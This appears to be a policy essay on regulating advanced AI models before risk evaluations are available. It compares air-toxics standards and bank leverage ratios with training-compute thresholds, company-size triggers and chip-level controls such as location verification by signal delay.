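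Congress still required risk assessment, but after the standards were set. Within eight years of most standards, EPA had to examine the remaining risk and tighten the standard if the public still lacked an ample margin of safety. EPA's independent Science Advisory Board doubted that science could supply the information Congress wanted. The reviews also ran late. The first, for coke ovens, was due in November 2001, but EPA's *Risk and Technology Review of the National Emissions Standards* gives its completion date as April 2005 and lists more than twenty others that EPA did not finish until 2020. During those years the plants at least had controls, which most would have lacked under the pre-1990 law.

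In 2000 an EPA official told a Senate committee that, in risk assessments with inadequate data on a pollutant, "we implicitly assume that the risks from that pollutant are zero". A rule that applies only once test results are available likewise treats an untested AI model as if it posed no risk.

It is much harder to say how much illness the programme prevented. The starting point is uncertain, because EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* puts annual cancer deaths from toxic air pollutants at 1,000 to 3,000 in one paragraph and 300 to 1,500 in the next. EPA's 1999 report to Congress on the remaining risk gave no concrete information about actual health effects on people living near the plants. A later EPA assessment, based on 1996 emissions, estimated that 200 million Americans faced a cancer risk above ten in a million from urban air toxics. But one estimate from the middle of the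 programme can't show what the standards had changed, so it adds little to the law's output legitimacy.

### The argument over uniform standards

Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart criticised technology-based standards in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), five years before Congress extended them to toxic air pollutants. They argued that uniform standards waste money, because some plants can cut pollution much more cheaply than others and the same pollution does more harm in some places than in others. They also thought such standards burden new plants most and give companies little reason to invent better controls. They preferred tradable permits, which let companies that can cut pollution cheaply sell their spare permits to companies that can't.

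Wendy Wagner defended the standards in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000). She argued that agencies can write them fairly quickly and enforce them without proving how much harm each plant does, and that the standards treat competitors alike.

The history of toxic air pollutants supports Wagner on speed, at least compared with the risk-based approach. It is weaker evidence about permits, which also work without a risk assessment of every plant. But toxic pollutants do most of their harm close to the source, so a plant that bought permits instead of cutting emissions could leave its neighbours exposed. Ackerman and Stewart's point about innovation is harder to answer. A standard copied from the best existing plants can't require anything no plant has yet done. The law requires EPA to look for better technology every eight years, but this helps only if companies have kept inventing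 it.

### Two ways to measure a bank's safety

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank with £100 of assets and £4 of capital becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than £4 in value. Since 1988 international agreements known as the Basel Accords have set minimum levels of capital.

Under the first accord, regulators sorted assets into a few broad categories, gave each a risk weight, and required capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so a £100 loan needed £8 of capital. Mortgages seemed safer and had a weight of 50%, so a £100 mortgage needed £4. Critics objected that this treated all mortgages alike, however risky the borrower. The second accord, in 2004, therefore encouraged banks to estimate the risk of their own loans with statistical models, and based their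 capital requirements on the results.

This made requirements more sensitive to risk but also much more complicated. Haldane and Madouros (2012) note in their Bank of England speech *The dog and the frisbee* that the first accord was 30 pages long and the second 347. They roughly estimate that a large bank's calculations could depend on several million parameters. Credit risk models typically drew on only 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to cover one crisis.

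A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total assets, with every asset counted equally regardless of risk. The third Basel accord, which regulators agreed in 2010, added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, so a bank needs at least £3 of capital for every £100 of assets, whether it holds government bonds or speculative loans.

### Which measure predicted failure

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed, meaning they collapsed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted capital ratios of failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly, but the leverage ratios of the failed banks were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average.

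They then looked at about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not, the opposite of the earlier result. Haldane and Madouros suggest two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets that only the weighted measure could detect. Or risk may be easier to measure accurately when banks are small and simple.

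Yang's *Predicting bank failures* (2016) examined 417 American bank failures between 2008 and 2012, separating large banks from small ones. The leverage ratio, the simpler measure, predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks but had no advantage for small ones. According to the paper's summary, both ratios mattered for small banks, while according to its introduction the risk-weighted ratio did better.

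*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to 116 large banks, 42 of which had failed. A leverage ratio below about 4.15% would have picked out 74% of the banks that failed, but also 35% of those that survived. The simple measure was better than the risk-weighted one, but not especially precise. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Haldane and Madouros had presented early results from the same research. The risk-weighted ratios came from the first accord, which used a few broad categories, so the test could not show how the later, more complicated models would have done.

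Aikman and colleagues studied those models in a simulation. They used default rates on corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011 to generate long artificial histories of losses on a typical loan portfolio, then compared three ways of setting capital: a model that estimated risk from the previous five years, a single weight for all corporate loans, and fixed weights based on credit ratings.

| Share of years in which losses exceeded required capital | Five-year model | Single weight | Weights by credit rating |
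| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| B-rated loans | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Riskiest loans (CCC-C) | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |

The model was supposed to set too little capital only once in a thousand years, but it did so about once in a hundred. After a few quiet years, the last crisis dropped out of its data, so the capital it required fell just before banks needed it. The simple rules also required more capital overall, which would make any rule look safer. But when Aikman and colleagues scaled down the fixed credit-rating weights to require the same average capital as the model, they still did better.

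The model clearly outperformed the fixed weights on the riskiest loans, though it required two to three times as much capital. Defaults on these loans were frequent enough for the model to learn from, and the fixed weights were far too low. The model improved with more data, and needed roughly 20 years of it to reach its target for the whole portfolio.

### A simple rule underneath a complex one

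The usual objection to the leverage ratio is that it encourages banks to take more risk. If a safe loan and a risky loan require the same capital, a bank has a reason to make the risky one, which usually pays more interest. The ratio then becomes a less reliable indicator of a bank's risk because regulators are using it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Regulators had adopted risk weights partly to prevent this.

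Banks can get around risk weights too. Yang cites research finding that banks reported lower risk after they began using their own models, and that the effect was stronger at banks short of capital. A leverage ratio limits what a bank can gain this way, because below a certain point a lower estimate of risk no longer reduces the capital the bank must hold.

Haldane and Madouros therefore want regulators to treat the two ratios more equally. The weighted requirement limits banks that hold many risky assets, and the unweighted one limits banks that underestimate their risks. In the simulation by Aikman and colleagues, setting a simple minimum on the model's estimate of default risk removed every shortfall on loans rated AA to B, and it generally required less capital than fixed weights based on credit ratings.

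Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues describe a study on the Bank of England's staff blog that used 2006 data on 76 large banks. They tested how well the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding identified banks that would fail, alone and in combination. The leverage ratio alone did as well as all three together when the goal was to catch fewer than 80% of the failures. Above that level, the combination raised fewer false alarms. In North America, where regulators already enforced the leverage ratio, it did worse than the risk-weighted ratio. That fits Goodhart's law, but Buckmann and colleagues note that the risks may simply have differed between regions.

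A simple rule is also easier for outsiders to check. Haldane and Madouros cite a survey in which more than half of investors did not understand or trust banks' risk weights. Anyone with a bank's accounts can calculate a basic leverage ratio, although someone still has to decide what counts as an asset. The older American ratio left out commitments that banks kept off their balance sheets, and the third Basel accord included them.

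### What carries over to AI

The backstop is the easiest part to apply to AI. A regulator could require basic safeguards for every advanced model and let evaluation results add to them but never remove them. A late or mistaken result would then do less damage. The air pollution programme similarly imposed controls first and reviewed risk later. In the break-even model above, this combination also cost less than either the proxy or evaluation alone.

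The banking evidence also suggests that simple rules are likely to do well when the institutions being regulated are few and complicated. Measuring risk worked better for thousands of small, similar banks than for a hundred large, complicated ones. Advanced AI models are more like the large banks, because there are few of them, each generation differs from the last, and there is little history to learn from.

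AI regulators lack other conditions that helped these earlier regulators. The 1990 law could base its standards on the best plants because their controls demonstrably reduced emissions. A regulator that copied the best AI developers' safeguards might adopt ones that fail against a determined attacker, and Ziosi and colleagues found that experts do not yet agree on what good practice is. There are also very few leading developers. In a category with six companies, the "best five" would be nearly all of them, so the minimum standard would be close to what the industry already does.

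The harms were also better known. EPA could estimate cancer deaths, though only to within a factor of ten. Bank researchers could test a proposed rule against dozens of past failures and count how many it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because there is no comparable record of past cases.

Most toxic pollution does its damage gradually, so a risk review that comes years late can still prevent later illness. After a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress included separate duties for sudden disasters in the 1990 law. Companies that hold large amounts of very dangerous substances must assess what could go wrong, run a prevention programme and prepare an emergency response. The worst AI risks look more like sudden disasters than gradual pollution, so these duties may be a more useful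 precedent than the standards for routine emissions.

Finally, regulators could measure tons of pollutant and the value of assets in pounds, and both were fairly directly related to the harm. Training compute and company size are just as easy to measure, but they are less directly related to harm.

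## Rules triggered by training compute or company size

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute as a proxy for danger when they want to regulate AI models before anyone has measured how dangerous they are. Some have also used company size. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it before training starts.

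### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. The usual estimate is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25 and the model would be above the threshold, though users might not notice any difference. Suppose the developer instead keeps to 15 trillion tokens and uses another 10% of compute on reasoning training, which rewards the model for working through hard problems to a correct answer.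 The total would be 9.9 × 10^24, still below the threshold, but the model might be much better at mathematics and science.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of these chips would take a little over five weeks to reach the EU's threshold, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

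Specialists disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They point out that later stages usually add about 1% and at most about 14%, and that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. A recital (explanatory passage) to the EU Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

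The wider count, which includes reasoning training, suits recent trends better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind that compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could therefore soon make up most training compute, which a rule that ignored it would miss.

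### The thresholds now in law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act then classifies it as a model with systemic risk, meaning that it could significantly affect the whole EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a model below this threshold the same way if it judges the model to have equivalent capabilities or impact.

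In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and several states have since passed laws. California's SB 53 covers developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. It adds duties for "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to be close to California's law and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois has followed with SB 315.

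| Law | Who it covers | Duties that need no evaluation result | Duties that consist of evaluation or depend on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, report serious incidents, secure the model and its physical infrastructure | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers; large developers also publish a safety framework | Large developers assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries |
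| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, by the same two tests | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Carry out the risk assessments that the framework describes |

### A filter or a trigger

Lawmakers can use a compute threshold to select models for evaluation and let the results determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler mainly recommend this use. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they think it generally shouldn't determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. But if evaluation permanently lags, the threshold only identifies models whose risks evaluators will understand too late.

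A compute threshold can also directly trigger duties that don't require test results, such as securing model weights or reporting incidents. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safeguards based on compute, as long as regulators can remove the ones that turn out to be unnecessary. A permanent lag in risk evaluation delays the evidence needed to remove a safeguard, so lawmakers should choose duties they would be willing to leave in place for years.

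So far, laws have used compute as a direct trigger mostly for light duties, which require companies to notify, publish and report. The main exception is the EU's security requirement, which directly makes it harder to steal a model. These laws are therefore weak evidence about whether compute is an accurate enough trigger to justify expensive safeguards.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds begins with scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its prediction errors. More compute tends to reduce errors, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing a company's secrets. Using more compute costs more, so a threshold automatically spares small developers. A threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that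 cuts compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests and risk estimates are better proxies for danger than training compute. But they argue that regulators cannot obtain these easily and early enough to use them as a first filter, and that the number of users, another possible measure, is unknown before release. Their case for compute is stronger if evaluation always comes late, even though they want high compute to trigger evaluation.

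Epoch AI's attempt to find every model above the EU's training compute threshold provides some evidence that compute and capability are linked. When a developer had not published enough information, Epoch AI estimated a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close given that training compute varies by many orders of magnitude. This result is for conventional language models of a similar date. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores may relate to compute differently.

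### Why the link is weakening

The joint essay by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers describes three problems with compute as a proxy. One is that some kinds of training add far more capability per operation than others. The essay's example is GPT-4o and o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. The extra training for o1 probably used less than 10% of the compute that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o, and the same amount of further pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

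These compute figures are best guesses, and it is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. o1 also uses more compute for each answer, so the gain did not come from training alone. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. It scored 10% on a 2024 American mathematics competition when its reasoning training began and 71% after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

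DeepSeek has reported that this base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding another fifth brings the total to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than half the EU threshold and about 4% of the American one.

The rules also often miss some uses of compute, most importantly distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling a larger one called Behemoth. Current policies typically count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher, so a small model can inherit abilities from a training run that is not included in its total.

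New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A rule would have to cover other techniques too. Microsoft used GPT-4o to produce synthetic training data for phi-4, a small model, and this took compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget. The EU counts compute used to produce synthetic data, but Biden's executive order did not. Neither counts the compute that developers use for reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

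The last problem is that people add tools, scaffolds and longer reasoning after training, which makes the system more capable without increasing its training compute.

OpenAI's releases show that training compute and capability can diverge. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier, but it probably used less training compute because OpenAI put more of its effort into reasoning training. A regulator who judged capability by training compute would probably have rated GPT-4.5 as the more capable model.

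Developers could also exploit these gaps on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. Their work weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that compute thresholds are hard to evade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a stronger criticism from the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

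### How much the replies save

Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. A threshold has to identify models that deserve attention, but it doesn't have to rank them correctly. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 both probably exceeded the EU's threshold, so ranking them wrongly would not have mattered under the EU Act. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. As reasoning training uses more compute, more reasoning models will exceed a threshold that counts it.

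This is a good argument for using training compute to find the first model with a dangerous ability, but a much weaker one for using it to find every such model. Once a leading company has shown that an ability is possible, others can distil it or reproduce it with better methods, and their models may fall below the compute threshold. An ability that helps someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous in a model trained with less compute.

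Safeguards on the first model are still useful because they give everyone else time to prepare. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on the sale of dangerous biological materials. The value of a compute threshold therefore depends on how quickly developers with smaller budgets catch up, and on whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the followers, and would be enough if steady progress in pre-training were the only change. But developers also keep changing their methods, and Epoch AI notes that researchers don't yet understand how much each method adds or how the methods interact.

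### The dispute over the EU's line

When EU legislators chose the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2023, only the largest models were above it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that year, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were at or above the threshold, and it could not rule out another 22 that were probably below. The highest estimate was for xAI's Grok-3, at 46 times the threshold. The lowest were for models such as Inflection-2, Mistral Large and Aramco's Metabrain, at 1.0 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. These three date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind today's leading models, so the threshold may cover them unnecessarily, though nobody has proved them harmless.

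The number of models above compute thresholds will keep rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would help only for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a plausible range of 61 to 528 in 2030. In its central scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6 times a year. At that rate, raising a threshold tenfold delays the growth in the number of models above it by about a year and a half.

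France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, which gives some idea of what is at stake for France. Governments may reasonably weigh costs to their own industry, but moving the threshold for this reason will not necessarily make it match the danger any better.

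There are technical arguments for both lowering and raising a training-compute threshold. Heim and Koessler observe that better training methods are a reason to lower it, since models now need less compute to reach the same ability. But a regulator that learns that models just above the threshold pose little risk has a reason to raise it. These can both be true at once, in which case lowering the threshold misses fewer risky models but covers more low-risk ones, and raising it does the opposite.

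The Act lets companies rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With that notice, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, the classification stands. If the Commission designated a model by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

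If test results come too late to support such a submission, a provider has to rely on facts about how it built the model. It could show, for example, that the training data contained almost no biology or computer code, though that argument is weaker if customers can fine-tune the model. Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported both a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism, which suggests they thought the existing procedure was insufficient.

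The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51, in the text published by ai-act-law.eu, requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It has moved slowly. In July 2025 it planned to brief national governments that September. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

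Enforcement began anyway in August 2026. Amendments to the Act in July had left the duties on general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. There is no sign that the Commission has changed the threshold since. National representatives on the EU's AI Board met on 18 November, and Uuk's (2026) summary of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* lists no decision on the threshold.

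### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models from growing as it does under a fixed one. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. A regulator could keep up with the roughly 11 notable new models that would meet this test in 2030 under Epoch AI's central projection. The same projection puts the total above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP at 235 by then.

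But companies would find a threshold set relative to the frontier harder to plan around, because whether a model counts would depend on what competitors had done, and competitors often keep their training runs secret. Models would also drop out of the rule as the frontier moved on, without having become any safer. Letting them drop out makes sense if the aim is to watch for new abilities, but much less sense if it is to stop people from misusing existing ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI with a 12-month threshold and acknowledges that time-based thresholds have their own problems.

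### Counting compute when the model runs

Using more compute for inference, when a model answers a request, can make the model more capable, so a rule could count that compute too. *Beyond Training* compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none ties a duty to inference. It concludes that training thresholds remain useful for spotting potentially capable models early but do not govern what happens after training.

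A rule based on inference compute could count either the total across all users or the amount used on a single task. The total mostly measures popularity, so a widely used translation service would exceed almost any limit. The amount per task is closer to a measure of capability, because a model that works on one problem for days can do things that it cannot do in a minute. A company that hosts its own model can measure this amount and could, for example, check a customer's identity before allowing very long runs. Nobody can measure it reliably for a model whose weights are public. Users could also avoid a per-task limit by dividing a long task into short ones or spreading it over several accounts. Inference compute can be measured only once people are using the model, so it cannot trigger any duty that has to begin earlier.

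### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out the main alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply the rules to the largest AI developers, identified by something like annual spending on AI research and development, instead of using individual models as the trigger. Many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and what it does with models it never releases.

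Spending is also less sensitive than training compute to changes in technique. A company may move money from pre-training to reasoning training, synthetic data or distillation, but it all stays in the same research budget. The regulator does not have to decide which of thousands of experiments contributed to which model. Epoch AI's joint essay also mentions regulating organisations as a way to avoid arguments about what counts as compute.

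Revenue is simpler still, because accountants already check it, but a laboratory that raised billions of dollars from investors and sold nothing would have none, however advanced its models. California's extra duties would not apply to it, though the basic ones would if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A spending test would cover such a laboratory but would be easier to manipulate, since a company has to decide which salaries and computers belong to AI research. Either test should include affiliated companies, as California's does, or developers could avoid it by splitting up.

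A company's size shows whether it could build a dangerous model, but not which of its models are dangerous. A company-level trigger therefore suits company-wide duties, such as security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It is a poor basis for restricting what a particular model may do, because the same restrictions would apply to everything else the company makes.

### The four test cases

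| Trigger | Large harmless model | Small dangerous model | Model made stronger after release | Model used only inside its developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed training compute | Burdened | Missed | Status stays the same | Covered if the law reaches unreleased models |
| Compute relative to the frontier | Burdened until the frontier moves on | Missed | May drop out of the rule | Covered if the law reaches unreleased models and the regulator knows the largest run |
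| Inference compute | Burdened if use is heavy | Missed unless use is heavy | Sometimes caught on hosted services | Covered if the developer must report its own use |
| Company spending | Burdened | Missed | Covered if the developer is large | Covered |
| Company revenue | Burdened if sales are high | Missed | Covered if the developer's sales are high | Covered unless the developer sells little |

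The developer of the large harmless model may be able to avoid the rules without a risk evaluation. The EU and California thresholds apply only to general-purpose models, so it can argue that a system for translating and summarising documents is too narrow to count. Officials can decide this early because it depends on what the model is for. If they reject the argument, the company has to notify, report and secure its model, which is a modest burden for a firm that can afford such a large training run.

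All of these triggers miss small models that are dangerous. The Commission could designate such a model, but it would first have to learn that the model exists and what it can do, which again requires evaluation. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to address part of this problem. A lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data would also help, as long as regulators could identify those models by their training data.

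How compute-based rules treat a model made stronger after release depends largely on whether someone retrains it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another's model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Building a scaffold around the model uses no training compute, so the scaffold's author acquires no duties. A rule based on company size still holds the original developer responsible if that developer is large. The developer can respond if it hosts the model, but can do little if the weights are public.

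Laws differ most on models that a company uses only internally. The EU Act mainly covers models on the market, and one of its recitals excludes some purely internal uses. California requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries give officials some warning that such a model exists, but they still rely on the company's own evaluation, which may be late.

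### Whether companies have reason to accept a crude number

*Frontier AI Auditing* says compute, revenue and spending thresholds are popular because they are easier to administer and explain than better measures, and because companies can predict how the rules will apply to them. But a threshold is harder to justify once it no longer matches the danger. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the EU's compute thresholds as a departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one way of building a product over another. The criticism has some force, because two companies may sell equally capable models, yet the one that distilled its model may escape duties that apply to the one that trained from scratch. A company-level trigger treats the two more equally if they are of similar size. Its cost is also easier to defend, since large developers can afford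 to comply, though wealth alone does not show that a company is dangerous.

Equal treatment also requires that someone check the figures. For now, regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could easily be above or below the American threshold. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups point out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about compute use.

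## Controls built into AI chips

A regulator could verify a developer's claims about compute by checking the chips that did the computing. Hardware-enabled controls are features of a chip, or of software tied to it, that report facts about its use or restrict what people can do with it. They work even if nobody has evaluated the model. They are also hard for a large developer to avoid, because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips.

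### Four functions, mostly still proposals

Location checks show roughly where a chip is. They are already in commercial use, though so far their purpose has been to find smuggled chips, not to supervise AI developers.

Workload attestation would prove what kind of work a chip did, such as training a model or answering users' requests, and how many operations it took. Part of the technology exists. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out that modern AI chips can already prove their configuration to a distant computer, and that major cloud providers use this feature. But proving that a chip started with approved software doesn't prove what a customer's program computed. Workload attestation for a whole training run is still a proposal.

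Renewable licences, a proposed control, would let a chip run only for a limited time or number of operations. A government or manufacturer would issue the licence as a digitally signed file, and a protected component on the chip would check the signature and expiry date. If nobody renewed the licence, the chip would stop or slow down. The think tank CNAS (2024) has sketched a security module for data-centre chips that could support various controls. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify the licence before connecting.

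The last function limits how many chips can work together. A chip might exchange data at full speed only with others in an approved group, so that its owner could not combine thousands of chips for one training run. Nobody has deployed this either, but Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, once sold a cruder version in China. Its H800 was a variant of the H100 with slower links to other chips. DeepSeek has reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so slower links alone did not prevent an advanced training run.

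### Locating a chip by signal delay

The most promising location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and sends it back. The server verifies the signature and notes how long the exchange took. The random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the key stops another computer from answering in the chip's place. The server then calculates:

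greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a server receives a chip's answer 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

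The chip's owner can add delay but can't remove it, so the chip can seem farther from a server than it is, but not nearer. Suppose the server is in Singapore and smugglers have taken the chip to Beijing, about 4,500 km away. The answer takes at least 45 milliseconds, and changing the software can't reduce that to 10. Each server's response time places the chip within a circle around that server, so with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Adding delay makes the circles larger. The chip could then be almost anywhere, which gives a regulator reason to ask the owner about the delay.

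The calculation assumes that the signal travels through fibre and that the key stays secret. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so if someone has a private radio link, the safe limit for a 10-millisecond answer is 1,500 km. Smugglers who extracted the key could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer while the chip worked in China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticises the 2025 draft of the main American bill on chip tracking for not specifying how officials would verify a chip's location if someone compromised its protected environment.

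Location checks based on distance can't always show which side of a border a chip is on. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not to tell whether a chip is in China or in a data centre just outside its border. The checks also work only on chips that are plugged in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that they reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

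### What the checks cost

The 20-mile estimate comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its September 2026 study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five ways of locating a chip: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The study judged methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria.

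The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. There was no scenario in which physical inspections found more diverted chips per dollar than the other method. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a supplement, because officials can use a suspicious delay to decide where to look, but someone still has to check the site in person.

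The software itself seems cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Its effect on smuggling is harder to predict. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but such figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate from the schemes that investigators discovered. Feldgoise says that location checks would make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter.

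### From a bill to Nvidia's own requirement

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House a few days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The bill would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The department would choose among facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals, which check a chip's location by signal delay, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Officials could then locate a chip, but Infobae points out that the bill would give them no power to disable one that smugglers had diverted.

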